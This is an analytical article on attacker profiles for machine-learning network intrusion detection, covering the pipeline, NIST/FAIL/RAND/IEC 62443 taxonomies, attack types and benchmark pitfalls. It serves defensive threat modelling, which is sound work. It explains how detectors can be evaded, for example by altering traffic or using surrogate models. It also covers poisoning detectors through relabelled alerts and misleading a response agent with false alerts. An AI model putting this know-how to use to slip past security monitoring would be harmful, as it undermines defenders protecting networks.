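# Attacker profiles for machine-learning intrusion detection: the script kiddie, the evasive attacker and the insider with model access

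## How an intrusion detection ensemble works and where it can be attacked

An attacker profile describes what one kind of attacker wants and can reach, and how the defender has to respond. Security teams write these profiles to decide which attacks a system must withstand. Three profiles matter for a network monitored by several machine-learning models together. A script kiddie is an outsider who runs ready-made attack tools unchanged and knows nothing about the models. An evasive attacker is also an outsider, but alters malicious traffic to escape detection, with partial knowledge of the models and little or no feedback on whether the alterations work. An insider with model access can read or change the models, their training data or their settings.

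The research literature is a poor guide to which attacks are likely, so a team has to choose which ones to prepare for. Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021) found in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that many published attacks assume an opponent who knows everything about the detector or can test unlimited inputs against it unnoticed. A team that prepares for those opponents first may spend its effort on the wrong problem. It may even conclude that machine-learning detectors are inherently unreliable, which Apruzzese and colleagues reject.

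A network intrusion detection system (NIDS) is software that examines network traffic and raises alerts about suspected attacks. The older kind compares traffic with signatures, which are descriptions of known attacks. Signature tools such as Snort, which dates from 1998, remain among the most widely deployed, according to *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025), and machine-learning detectors have joined them since the mid-2010s. Signatures raise few false alarms but miss attacks that nobody has described. A detector that learns what normal traffic looks like can catch some new attacks but raises more false alarms, as Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues (2024) explain in their survey *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. An ensemble combines the outputs of several detection models into one verdict, with the aim of outperforming any single model.

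### One flow through the system

Suppose an intruder has taken over an office workstation and is copying files from it to an outside server. The company's border router sends the NIDS a copy of every packet. Software then groups the packets into a flow, a summary record of one exchange between two machines, and computes its features, the measured properties that a model takes as input, such as the exchange's duration, the number of packets and the number of bytes sent each way. *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (Isidoro Román, 2026) describes a small open-source NIDS that computes 28 features per flow. None depends on packet contents, so the system can also handle encrypted traffic.

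The features and packets go to three member models:

- **Boosted decision trees** read the flow features. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about the numbers, and each new tree corrects errors that the earlier ones left.
- **A neural network** reads the packet sequence itself (order, sizes, timing) and outputs a score for how likely an attack is.
- **An autoencoder** compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. Because its training data contain only benign traffic, it reconstructs familiar traffic well and unfamiliar traffic badly, and a large error counts as a sign of attack.

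Someone has to choose the error threshold above which an autoencoder raises an alarm. Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, set it at the 95th percentile of errors on benign training data, so one benign training sample in twenty exceeds it. That would be too many false alarms for a busy network. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, allowed an autoencoder on flow features a false-alarm rate of one percent, and it caught on average only 4.6 percent of the flows in six attack families, which shows that a model can learn normal traffic and still miss abnormal traffic.

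Ensembles mix model types because different types may fail on different inputs. Many attacks on neural networks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input lowers the attack score fastest. *SHIELD-IDS* (2026) adds boosted trees to an intrusion detection ensemble because their output changes in steps, which leaves no gradient to follow.

A combination rule turns the members' outputs into one verdict. The example system uses a majority vote, so the file copy raises an alert if at least two of the three models label it an attack. *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) instead trains a further model to weigh the members' predictions, then passes anything that model classifies as benign to an autoencoder for a second check. Isidoro Román's system takes the higher of two detectors' scores, so a high score from either one is enough to raise an alert.

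Organisations respond to alerts in different ways. An analyst may review them, but *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (2026) starts from the observation that there are reliably more alerts than analysts can handle. Isidoro Román's system blocks the sender's address at the firewall without waiting for a person.

The analysts' verdicts later become training data. *Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems* (2026) describes a web attack detector that works this way. Analysts add or correct labels in a shared collection of events. The software checks the models against that collection every day, and trains and deploys replacements if accuracy falls below 90 percent.

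### Who can reach each stage

If the company runs the system itself, access normally looks like this:

| Stage | Who can change it | Who can read it or see its output |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic capture | Network administrators; anyone who sends traffic affects what it records | Network and NIDS administrators |
| Feature extraction | Engineers who maintain the NIDS | The same engineers; outsiders can guess many of the features |
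| Member models | Engineers who train and deploy them | The same engineers |
| Combination rule and thresholds | Engineers who maintain the NIDS | The same engineers |
| Alerts | Analysts, who close or relabel them | Analysts and administrators |
| Automatic block | Administrators who set the blocking policy | Administrators, and indirectly the sender whose traffic stops arriving |
| Retraining data | Engineers, and analysts who label events; outsiders indirectly, by sending traffic | Engineers and labelling analysts |

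An outsider appears only at the edges of this table, and most research makes the same assumption. *On the Evaluation of Sequential Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (2021) gives the attacker one or more compromised machines inside the network, but no access to the software that exports flows and no knowledge of the training data. Isidoro Román assumes that attackers cannot manipulate feature extraction. Apruzzese and colleagues exclude direct tampering with the NIDS because an attacker who controls the defensive system has more direct ways to reach their goals than a subtle attack on a model. That argument is fair for an outsider, who would first have to break in, but an insider already has access and may prefer a change so subtle that colleagues never look for it.

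Automatic blocking helps the defender, but it can also show an outside attacker that their traffic was detected. Alerts appear only on the administrators' console, whereas an intruder who controls machines at both ends of a connection can notice that traffic has stopped arriving. Apruzzese and colleagues add that the intruder must still know that the block came from the NIDS, and that every trial risks discovery by some other defence. An outsider's traffic may also end up in the training set when the system is next retrained, but the outsider cannot know whether it did without seeing that set. The analysts' labelling interface is a much surer way to influence the training data, and more people usually have a login to it than can access the models.

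When a vendor runs the NIDS, the vendor holds the training data and the models, and the customer receives alerts and can perhaps add a few rules. The customer's staff lose most of their power over the models, but an attacker who reached the vendor's training data could affect every organisation that uses the product.

### A response agent

The example system also has a response agent that can isolate a machine from the network. It is trained by reinforcement learning (RL). During training, the agent tries actions, receives a reward (a number that scores the result), and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions from observations) so that higher-scoring choices become more likely. Unlike a detection model, which labels each flow separately, an RL agent takes actions that change what it observes next. Once it isolates the workstation, the file copy stops, and so do the alerts about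 it.

Du and Kiekintveld (2026), in *FOE-Dreamer*, trained such an agent on a test network of eight machines running real software. Every five seconds the agent receives, for each machine, the number of new alerts, whether the machine is up and whether an intruder has touched a decoy. It can isolate a machine, reboot it, increase its logging, plant a decoy or do nothing. The reward penalises both the intruder's progress and disruption to users. The agent cannot directly observe whether an intruder controls a machine, and alerts are ambiguous evidence. In their scenario, an administrator's routine health check produces a port scan that looks exactly like an intruder's reconnaissance. Anyone who can influence the alerts therefore has some influence over which machines the agent isolates.

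### Attacking the network and attacking the models

Every intruder attacks the network, and a script kiddie attempts nothing else. Network attacks include breaking into the workstation, stealing passwords, moving to other machines and copying the files. Attacks on the models are separate. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. It leaves attacks on the platforms that host the models to ordinary cybersecurity.

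Switching off the NIDS server is a serious but ordinary attack, whereas an employee who relabels a month of alerts so that the next model won't flag similar activity has attacked the model. An evasive attacker who copies files and tries to make the copying look like a backup is attacking the network and the models at the same time.

One of the two scripted intruders in Du and Kiekintveld's tests withdraws from a machine at the first sign of a decoy, but this caution does not count as an attack on the agent's learned components. The intruder never tries to mislead them, which Du and Kiekintveld put out of scope. Their results are evidence about intruders on the network, but don't show how the agent would fare against someone who targets its policy.

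Attackers can also make benign traffic look malicious, and the survey *Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) includes attacks of this kind. The false alerts waste analysts' time if they review every alert, and may cause a response agent that can isolate machines to take a healthy server offline.

### Terms for attacks on models

**Evasion** is altering malicious input so that a trained model labels it benign. For example, the intruder might slow the file copy until its flow resembles the nightly backup. **Poisoning** is corrupting training data or the training process so that the resulting model makes the mistakes the attacker wants. An analyst who marks every transfer to the intruder's server as benign poisons the next version of the boosted trees. Evasion does not change the models, so the intruder has to disguise each new transfer, whereas a poisoned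 model keeps making the same mistake until someone finds the cause and retrains it.

Attackers have one of three levels of knowledge about a model. A **white-box** attacker knows all of its internals, like the engineer who can open the trees and read every threshold. A **gray-box** attacker knows some of them, and might know that the company runs an autoencoder on packet timings but not know its learned weights. A **black-box** attacker knows none of them. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical kind because they need only a system's normal interface. This is true for a model behind a public web service, where anyone can submit an input and read the output. The example NIDS returns its output to the company's own staff, so a black-box attacker may see no output at all.

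A **feature-space** attack changes the numbers that a model receives, for example by writing a longer duration into the file copy's flow record. A **problem-space** attack changes the real traffic from which software computes those numbers, for example by making the intruder's program pause so that the exchange lasts longer. Outsiders can carry out only problem-space attacks, because feature-space attacks require control of feature extraction. They also cannot change every feature, because they do not control the victim's replies. Zaro's experiments use 82 flow features and count 42 as open to the attacker, mostly the sizes, counts and timing of the packets the attacker sends.

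Most experiments work in feature space, altering the numbers computed from traffic rather than the packets themselves, and their results can differ greatly from those with real packets. Zaro checked altered flows against simple identities, such as bytes per second equalling bytes divided by duration, and found that between 74 and 93 percent broke at least one, depending on the attack method and the size of the change. Recomputing the dependent numbers barely changed the detection rates, so the inconsistencies did not explain the attacks' success, but consistent numbers still do not prove that any real packets would produce them. Bunzel and Siwakoti tested altered packets against an autoencoder. Changing packet timings in memory clearly shifted the autoencoder's error, but saving the packets to a file rounded times to whole microseconds and forced timestamps to run forward, and the error returned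 almost to its value for the unaltered attack. A team that sees a high success rate in a feature-space study should ask for the packets before redesigning its system.

A **surrogate model** is an attacker's own imitation of the target. An outsider who cannot query the company's autoencoder can train another one on benign traffic from similar devices. Bunzel and Siwakoti assume this kind of gray-box attacker. The surrogate is useful because of **transfer**, the tendency of an input that fools one model to fool another. A file copy reshaped to pass the surrogate may also pass the company's autoencoder, and perhaps its neural network.

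How well attacks transfer varies widely. Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, altered attack samples to fool one surrogate neural network and tried them on fifteen detection models. On average, 41 percent of the altered samples passed as normal before defences were added. Zaro's results are less favourable to the attacker. At the largest changes tested, which Zaro treats as a stress test, a small neural network on flow features still caught 75.8 percent of attack flows altered against a surrogate, but only 22.0 percent of those altered with full knowledge of the network. Boosted trees caught 99.9 percent of the flows altered against the surrogate. The two studies used different data and a different mix of attack methods, so neither predicts what would happen on the example system. In an ensemble, transfer between members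 also matters. Alatawi warns that combining models does not automatically make them robust, especially when they share the same weaknesses. In a majority vote of three, an attack can pass by exploiting a weakness that two members share.

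## What an attacker profile specifies

A profile is specific enough when two testers who read it would build much the same test. To be that specific, it needs five fields: the attacker's goal, knowledge, control and budget, and the response the defender has to make. Researchers and standards bodies have published several schemes for describing attackers, but each covers some of these fields well and omits others.

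### The five fields

The goal is what the attacker wants from the detection system, and four goals cover most cases. A missed attack lets malicious traffic pass without an alert. An alert flood uses false alerts to overwhelm the analysts or mislead a response agent. A stolen model gives the attacker a copy or close imitation to study at leisure. A corrupted model keeps making errors that suit the attacker. Stealing or corrupting the model is usually a step towards a missed attack, but each has its own entry because the remedies differ.

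Knowledge and control are separate fields because an attacker can have one without the other. An auditor may be able to read every threshold in the ensemble but change none of them, while an intruder on a workstation can send any packets they like without knowing the thresholds. Vassilev and colleagues point out that read access can still matter a great deal, because the stronger white-box attacks depend on it.

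Budget covers time, money, queries (test inputs whose result the attacker gets to see) and tolerance for discovery. An attacker can use less of one only by using more of another. Apruzzese and colleagues explain that someone who probes a NIDS has to spread the probes out over time, because a burst of odd traffic sets off even simple statistical alarms. This can take days or weeks, which gives other defences more chances to detect the attack.

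The required response is the only field about the defender, and it cannot be filled in from a general taxonomy. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend an acceptable level of risk because it depends heavily on the application. A hospital that cannot tolerate having a healthy server isolated by mistake will write a different entry from a software company facing the same attacker.

### What the research taxonomies supply

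The taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is strongest on goals and control. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by three kinds of violation. An integrity violation makes a model produce the outputs the attacker wants. An availability breakdown denies people timely and reliable use of the system. A privacy compromise, which includes model theft, leaks information about the training data or the model.

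A missed attack is an integrity violation, and a stolen model is a privacy compromise. The alert flood is harder to classify because each false alert is an integrity violation, but the flood as a whole is meant to stop analysts from using the system, which is an availability breakdown. The NIST scheme treats poisoning as a method that can serve integrity or availability attacks, so a corrupted model is not a goal in itself. A NIDS profile can still list it as a goal, since an insider may corrupt a model long before anyone sends traffic past it.

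Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities that describe an attacker's control. An attacker may control the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs to the deployed model or the source code, and may have query access. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction under which the attacker can add training samples but someone else labels them. It applies to an outsider whose traffic ends up in the retraining set, because the company's analysts choose the labels, but not to an analyst who turns against the company.

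The list also shows when an attack needs more than one kind of access. In backdoor poisoning, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and then adds it to malicious inputs so that the model lets them through. According to Vassilev and colleagues, this is the only attack in the literature that requires control of both training data and deployed inputs. On the example network from the previous section, the attack would take an analyst and an intruder working together, or one person in both roles.

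The NIST scheme covers little about the attacker's budget. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical but don't otherwise rank the capabilities by how hard they are to obtain. They recommend white-box analysis mainly as a test against the worst case, which is a good reason to run the test but isn't evidence that a white-box attacker is likely.

The words "white-box" and "black-box" also hide a lot. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) noticed that one published "black-box" attacker knew every feature the target used, while another had only the raw data. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* they replaced the labels with four dimensions. Write an input as a list of features, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and suppose the target's owner trained it with algorithm A on a set of labelled examples S. The attacker then has:

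- **Features**, the subset R of features that the attacker can read;
- **Algorithms**, the learning algorithm A′ that the attacker uses to prepare the attack, which may or may not match A;
- **Instances**, the labelled examples S′ available to the attacker, perhaps part of S and perhaps a substitute;
- **Leverage**, the subset W of features that the attacker can modify.

R, A′ and S′ belong in the knowledge field and W in the control field. With separate fields, a profile can describe an outsider who has learned everything (R contains all n features, A′ = A, S′ = S) but still has a small W. Zaro's count of the flow features an attacker can change measures W. Features outside W can cancel out the effect of changes inside it, so perfect knowledge does not guarantee evasion.

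Suciu and colleagues list questions for each dimension, most of which a security team can ask about its own system. Which features could stay secret? Does the attacker know the type of algorithm? Do they have enough examples to train a decent model of their own? Which features can they modify, and with what side effects? Side effects matter for flows because many of their features depend on one another.

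The same dimensions work as a checklist for reading research. For each one, Suciu and colleagues ask whether a study states the attacker's limits and whether it tests them. One evasion study by Carlini and colleagues assumed complete knowledge of the model and its parameters but did not discuss knowledge of features. The evaluation of RONI, a defence that rejects training samples that individually damage accuracy, assumed that the training set was secret but did not test attackers who knew enough about everything else. Suciu and colleagues built a poisoning attack that got past RONI. They also found that an earlier evasion attack worked less well when they restricted the attacker on more dimensions. None of their four test systems was a NIDS (they used an image classifier, an Android malware detector and two predictors of security events), so their checklist applies to network intrusion detection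 more readily than their results do.

FAIL doesn't fully cover insiders. An analyst who relabels a month of alerts modifies no features, so the leverage dimension leaves out the most obvious thing an insider can do. Suciu and colleagues assumed an attacker who cannot choose the labels. Budget is one of the framework's three kinds of constraint, but it is mostly expressed as a count, such as a maximum number of queries or poisoned samples. A separate "defense" constraint covers what the attacker must do to get around existing protections.

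### Which powers are realistic

Apruzzese and colleagues designed their scheme for NIDSs in particular. It describes an attacker by five "powers":

- access to the training data, which may be read access, write access or none;
- knowledge of the feature set: none, partial or full;
- knowledge of the trained detection model, on the same three steps;
- an oracle, meaning feedback on the attacker's own inputs: absent, limited or unlimited;
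- manipulation depth: problem space or feature space.

They then rank the powers by how realistic they are for an attacker who already has a foothold on one or more machines in the network. The most realistic attacker alters real traffic and has partial knowledge of the features, but gets no feedback and has no access to training data. Such an attack requires few resources and only average skill. An attacker is unlikely to know nothing about the features, since all NIDSs analyse packets or summaries of them and an expert can guess many of the measurements.

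An attacker with an oracle ranks lower. Apruzzese and colleagues consider full feedback feasible mainly when the organisation uses a commercial product that the attacker can also buy. Access to the training data or detection model of an in-house system, and full knowledge of its features, rank lower still, because an outsider would first have to break into the machines that store them. Full power over a vendor's training data or model ranks last, along with attacks that work only in feature space.

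This ranking is based on reasoning about how organisations deploy a NIDS, not on a count of incidents. The reasoning is persuasive for outsiders, but much of it is reversed for insiders. Write access to training data is "not very realistic" for an intruder, whereas an analyst who labels alerts has it as a routine part of the job. Apruzzese and colleagues observe that this access does not reveal the feature set if the organisation stores its training data as raw packets and computes the features only just before training, as some may do.

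They also contrast poisoning with attacks on a finished model, which is useful for the response field. Poisoning can be extremely powerful, but an organisation can prevent it by denying attackers access to the training set. Attacks on a finished model may do less damage but are harder to prevent, because the attacker has more ways to mount them.

### Scales that grade attackers by resources

Security planners outside machine learning often grade attackers by what they can spend rather than by the details of their methods. They then match a level of protection to each grade, so these scales supply the two fields that the research taxonomies mostly leave blank.

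The research organisation RAND (2024) defined five grades of attacker "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, for companies that want to protect the weights of frontier AI models (the learned numbers that make a model work) from theft. An OC1 operation is comparable to one person with some security expertise spending several days and up to $1,000. OC2 is a broadly capable individual with several weeks and up to $10,000, and OC3 is ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million. The two highest grades describe state operations. OC4 is a hundred people working for a year on $10 million, and OC5 is a thousand people working for years on up to $1 billion.

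RAND set five security levels, SL1 to SL5, to match the five grades of attacker. It interviewed 32 experts, who helped rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each of 38 ways of stealing model weights is for each grade. RAND generally assigned a protective measure to the lowest level at which the attack it counters scored above 1.

RAND leaves insiders out of the threat model for SL2, though it warns that they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 is the first level to cover them, with measures such as an insider threat programme, approval by more than one person and fewer people with access. A disgruntled employee may have far less money and expertise than a crime syndicate, but RAND places both in OC3 because robust protection against either takes a comparable investment, even though the measures only partly overlap. OC3 is therefore more useful for planning a security budget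 than for describing a particular attacker.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the scale to the techniques and design know-how behind AI systems. It keeps the five grades, with insiders still at OC3, and pairs them with five "insight security levels". Know-how is harder to guard than weights because it also exists in documents, conversations and people's heads. An organisation can choose one level for its weights and another for its know-how. A NIDS team could separate its assets in the same way, because someone can easily reveal a design such as "three models, majority vote" in conversation, but not the trained models.

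According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the twenty experts in the workshop behind that report considered several methods feasible even for OC1, including those that rely on exposed passwords, misconfigured systems or former employees. These methods succeed mostly because of the defender's mistakes, so grading attackers by resources can be misleading. An attacker with $1,000 and a leaked login may have better access than a well-funded team without one.

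The RAND grades are useful for filling in the budget field of a NIDS profile, but a team should check what each listed measure is for before copying it, because neither RAND report is about deceiving a detector. RAND leaves out training-data poisoning because it is less likely to be part of a theft. Some of RAND's measures also rely on frontier models being too large to copy easily, while a boosted-tree detector may be small enough to attach to an email.

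Industrial plants use a different scale, the four security levels of IEC 62443, an international series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. The levels match countermeasures to the strength of the adversary, and ISAGCA, an industry alliance that promotes the series, describes them as follows. SL1 protects against "casual or coincidental" violation. SL2 covers intentional attacks with simple means, low resources, generic skills and low motivation. SL3 covers attacks with sophisticated means, moderate resources and motivation, and skills specific to control systems. SL4 covers attacks with the same means and skills as SL3 but "extended" resources and high motivation.

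The level can differ between kinds of protection. The IEC, the standards body that publishes the series jointly with the International Society of Automation, describes it as a list of seven numbers for each zone (a group of assets with shared security needs). Each number applies to one of seven requirements, which include user authentication, system integrity, confidentiality and timely response to events. A zone might be rated (3, 3, 3, 1, 2, 1, 3), where the 1 in fourth place means that confidentiality matters little in that zone. This rating would suit an alert-labelling interface, where the integrity of the labels may matter much more than their secrecy.

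The *(Cyber) Security Guideline* (2023) from the European railway groups EUG, EULYNX, RCA and OCORA shows how to get from an attacker to those numbers. It first describes attacker types by capability, motivation and resources. For each zone, an assessor then picks the strongest attacker type to consider, sets an initial level for each threat according to its impact, and lowers the level where local conditions reduce the danger. The resulting levels determine the protective measures. A NIDS team that follows this order can trace its response back to a particular attacker.

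The IEC wording does not assign insiders to a level. ISAGCA's *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems* lists accidental and intentional insiders among the threat actors, but people who apply the standard have had to choose a level for them. The manual for PLCnext, an industrial control platform, puts careless operators and maintenance staff at SL1. OT Security Notes (2026), a set of teaching notes, puts disgruntled employees at SL2, a low-resource level, alongside script kiddies, whereas RAND puts them in the same grade as organised crime. The placements differ because the IEC levels measure skill, resources and motivation, while RAND also takes access into account.

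Sources disagree about which security level (SL) covers even the script kiddie. An introductory set of OT Security Notes says SL1 covers threats from basic automated tools and scripts. ISCI's *62443 SL2 as a Minimum Baseline* (2024), from the group behind a certification programme for industrial products, argues that SL1 does not address intentional attacks. On that reading, anyone who deliberately runs an attack tool belongs at SL2, however little they understand the tool.

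### The three profiles, field by field

The script kiddie, the evasive attacker and the insider with model access are each shorthand for a set of entries in these schemes that tend to occur together.

| Field | Script kiddie | Evasive attacker | Insider with model access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Break into or disrupt the network; no goal concerning the models | Missed attack | Corrupted model, stolen model or missed attack; sometimes an alert flood |
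| Knowledge | None of the models | Partial: can guess many features and perhaps the model types, but not the learned values or thresholds | Whatever the job lets them read, from alert labels alone to every model |
| Control | Traffic that the tools produce by default | Traffic sent from machines they hold, which determines only some of the features | Labels, training data, models, thresholds or combination rule, depending on the job |
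| Budget | Days and little money; makes no deliberate queries; often careless about discovery | Weeks or longer; few or no useful queries; every trial risks discovery | Months of ordinary working access at almost no cost; discovery may end a career |
| Required response | Detect and block known tools reliably; no special hardening of the models | Test the whole system on altered real traffic; keep other defences that do not share the models' weaknesses | Limit and separate access; have a second person approve changes; keep clean copies of data and models |

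In RAND's terms, the script kiddie is an OC1 operation and the insider belongs to OC3. The evasive attacker has no upper limit and starts at about OC2, since Apruzzese and colleagues think average skill is enough for the most realistic attacks. This column covers both a lone criminal and a state agency, if they disguise their traffic without seeing the models. An organisation that expects a state agency should say so in the budget field, because a tester can't infer it from the column heading.

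The insider column covers the widest range of attackers. It includes both an analyst who can log in to label data and an engineer who can replace the combination rule. Because these insiders have little in common beyond being staff, a large organisation may need a separate copy of the column for each job.

### Cases that don't fit

An employee who downloads an attack tool and runs it at work resembles both a script kiddie and an insider. The case is plausible, since an article from the US National Academy of Engineering (NAE) describes a "robust market" of point-and-click attack software that equips malicious insiders. If the employee has no access to the models, the script kiddie profile fits, except that the control field must record that the attack starts inside the network. The example NIDS receives its packets from the border router, so it would not see traffic between two office machines.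 The required response must therefore include sensors elsewhere in the network.

A malicious analyst who labels alerts fits the insider profile even if they know little about machine learning, because marking an attack as benign takes one click. A colleague who does the same by mistake has no goal and so needs no attacker profile, but the effect on the training data is identical, and the same review of labels should catch both.

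An outsider who steals an analyst's password gains an insider's access, and for most purposes the profile should classify attackers by access. RAND notes that reducing insider risk also reduces the risk from attackers who pose as insiders, and requiring a second person's approval works against either. However, the thief has no job to lose and may have only days before someone notices a strange login, whereas the real analyst can wait for months. The entry should therefore list an insider's control but an outsider's budget. It should also list responses suited to the thief, since some differ from those for a real insider. A second login factor helps against a stolen password but not against the analyst who owns it, while background checks on staff help only against the analyst.

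Buying a copy of the company's NIDS product changes much less. The buyer can query their own copy without limit but doesn't control the company's installation, so they remain an evasive attacker with a larger budget. They may also learn little about the model's internals. Apruzzese and colleagues add that the buyer must find out which product the company uses and imitate its network, and that unusual settings at the company can still spoil the result. They reserve this case for skilled and highly motivated attackers.

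Experts sometimes use ordinary tools, perhaps because they are cheap and reveal nothing about who is using them. The operational-capacity scale handles this case well because it grades operations rather than people. OC1 explicitly includes experienced hackers who attack at random, and OC2 includes capable groups on low-priority work. By the same logic, an expert fits the script kiddie profile for as long as they run an unmodified tool and pay no attention to the models. Because the profile describes an attempt rather than a person, blocking a well-known tool doesn't show that its user is incompetent, and their next attempt may fit a different profile.

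An outsider who makes harmless traffic look malicious in order to overwhelm analysts with alerts fits none of the three profiles. This attacker is not hiding an attack, has no inside access and may understand the models quite well. A team that worries about alert floods has to write a fourth profile, and the five fields are enough to describe this attacker.

### Are the labels worth keeping?

These cases all arise because "script kiddie" describes skill, "evasive" describes intent and "insider" describes access, so one person can fit all three names. A purist would drop the names and describe every attacker by the profile's fields alone.

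Specifying an attacker element by element allows too many combinations for a team to work with. Apruzzese and colleagues allow four states for training data (none, read, write or both), three each for features, model and oracle, and two for manipulation depth. This makes 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 216 possible attackers, not counting differences in goals or budget. Many of the combinations make no sense, but a team is unlikely to sort through them all. It can remember three named profiles and discuss whether a test covers them.

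RAND makes a similar case for its own simplified scale. Without a shared reference, organisations can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what protection against a given attacker requires, although an overly prescriptive framework may distract them from their own needs. This supports having a short list, but not necessarily these three names. The lack of an alert-flood attacker suggests that the list could be better.

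RAND treats the title of each grade as only an intuitive example, which the written definition overrides. The same rule seems right for attacker profiles. If a profile titled "script kiddie" lists a working analyst's login under "control", the team should prepare for someone who can change the labels.

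## The script kiddie with ready-made tools

A script kiddie runs public tools unchanged, knows nothing about the detection models, and tries another target if the tools fail. Each attempt takes almost no effort, so there are many of them. An attacker who makes even a crude change to make the traffic look benign would fit the evasive profile instead.

Against a script kiddie, a team needs to test only whether the ensemble detects attacks that aren't designed to evade it. In 2021, *On the Evaluation of Sequential Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* reported scores above 99.5 percent on this task for two neural networks, using CIC-IDS2017, a popular collection of labelled traffic from a test network. The same networks could still perform poorly at a company, because attacks are much rarer in real traffic and may come from tools that the collection doesn't cover.

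### Recall, false alarms and rare attacks

Four measures describe ordinary detection:

- **Recall** is the share of malicious flows that the system flags.
- **False-positive rate** is the share of benign flows that it flags.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged flows that are malicious.
- **F1** combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), and is close to zero if either of them is.

Suppose a network carries 10 million flows a day, of which 1,000 are malicious. A detector with 99 percent recall flags 990 of them. If its false-positive rate is 0.1 percent, it also flags 9,999 of the 9,999,000 benign flows. Only 990 of the 10,989 alerts are then correct, a precision of about 9 percent. At one minute per alert, checking them all would take about 183 hours of work a day.

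Improving recall would barely help, since even perfect recall would add only ten true alerts. To make half the alerts true, the team would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.01 percent. Accuracy, the share of all flows labelled correctly, is not a useful measure here, because a program that labelled every flow benign would score 99.99 percent.

Some researchers set false-positive targets without doing this arithmetic. *From Detection to Response* (2026) describes a false-positive rate below 5 percent as critical for preventing alert fatigue. On the example network, a 5 percent rate would produce half a million false alerts a day.

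Small errors in a reported rate matter for the same reason. Isidoro Román gives a false-positive rate of 0.0002 percent for a test with two false alarms among 12,077 benign flows, but the correct figure is about 0.02 percent. At 10 million flows a day, the reported rate would mean 20 false alerts daily, while the correct rate would mean about 1,700. Two false alarms are also too few to estimate the rate with any confidence.

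Counting flows somewhat overstates the analysts' workload. A script kiddie's tool may open hundreds of connections from one address, so the 990 true alerts could come from a handful of attackers. Software that groups alerts by source can reduce them to a few cases. It can also group repeated false alarms, such as those a backup server sets off every night.

### Why benchmark scores may not carry over

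Isidoro Román tested how well boosted decision trees detect attacks from tools missing from their training data. The CIC-IDS2017 dataset covers a working week, with different attacks on different days. Román trained the trees on four fifths of the traffic from Tuesday, Thursday and Friday, set the alarm threshold on the remaining fifth, and used Wednesday's traffic only for the final test. Recall was 98.2 percent on the held-back fifth and 2.4 percent on Wednesday's traffic.

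Wednesday's attacks came almost entirely from denial-of-service tools, which are meant to overwhelm a web server, and none of those tools appeared on the training days. One of them, Hulk, produced 91.5 percent of the malicious flows. The trees gave its flows a median score of 0.0165 on a scale from 0 to 1. Nobody had adjusted Hulk to evade detection, but it sends large volumes of web requests, which look much like heavy legitimate traffic on the 23 features Román used. Lowering the alarm threshold to 0.01 raised recall to 55.9 percent, but it also raised false positives from 12 to 4,478 an hour.

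Precision on Wednesday was still 98.7 percent, because more than a third of that day's flows were malicious. With the same recall and false-positive rate, the example network would get about 24 true alerts and 1,800 false ones a day.

Even a recall of 2.4 percent still amounts to about 6,000 flagged flows, so someone would probably have noticed that the web server was under attack. The defender has far fewer chances to detect a break-in that needs only one or two flows than an attack with noisy tools.

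Models can also fail on a new network even when the attacks are much the same. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) trained models on CIC-IDS2017 and tested them on its 2018 successor, and vice versa. The two datasets share their features and attack types, and their creators used largely the same tools. In one of these tests, a random forest (many decision trees that vote) found 68.3 percent of the malicious flows, and the boosting method AdaBoost found 36.7 percent. Precision stayed fairly high for models trained on the 2017 data but fell markedly for those trained on the 2018 data.

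*Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports a similar failure between two other collections, UNSW-NB15 and TON_IoT. A random forest did best of three models when training and test data came from the same collection, but its performance dropped sharply when it was trained on either collection and tested on the other. However, the two collections share only seven features, so the models had less information than usual. The CIC tests are stronger evidence because they don't have this limitation. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) cites a study that found the same problem in industrial networks, where moving a model between three collections lowered macro-F1 (the average F1 across traffic classes) by up to 30 points.

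A company wants to know whether a model trained elsewhere will work on its own network, but researchers sometimes use "generalisation" to mean something much weaker. *From Detection to Response* credits its ensemble with strong generalisation because it reached 99.84 percent accuracy on one collection and 95.30 percent on another. The researchers had adjusted the ensemble's training for the second collection, so the result shows only that the design can learn both.

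### How an unchanged tool can evade a model

Many benchmark attacks are also too similar. *KNOWML* (Guo, Meroño Penuela and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that three popular datasets, including both CIC ones, contain attacks generated by automated tools with fixed configurations. A model can score well on such data by learning one version of each attack.

To test this, Guo and colleagues assembled 28 variants of three common attacks: two kinds of denial of service and password guessing against remote logins. They recorded some by running public tools between two machines, took others from existing collections and simulated the rest. The detectors learned only from benign traffic, and the researchers capped false positives at 0.1 percent, the rate in the worked example.

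The researchers combined three types of model with three existing feature sets, then compared the results with those from a feature set of their own. To build it, they had a language model read the code and documentation in 7,853 public repositories and list the options that attack tools offer. They turned the list into 214 features that measure the parts of traffic those options change.

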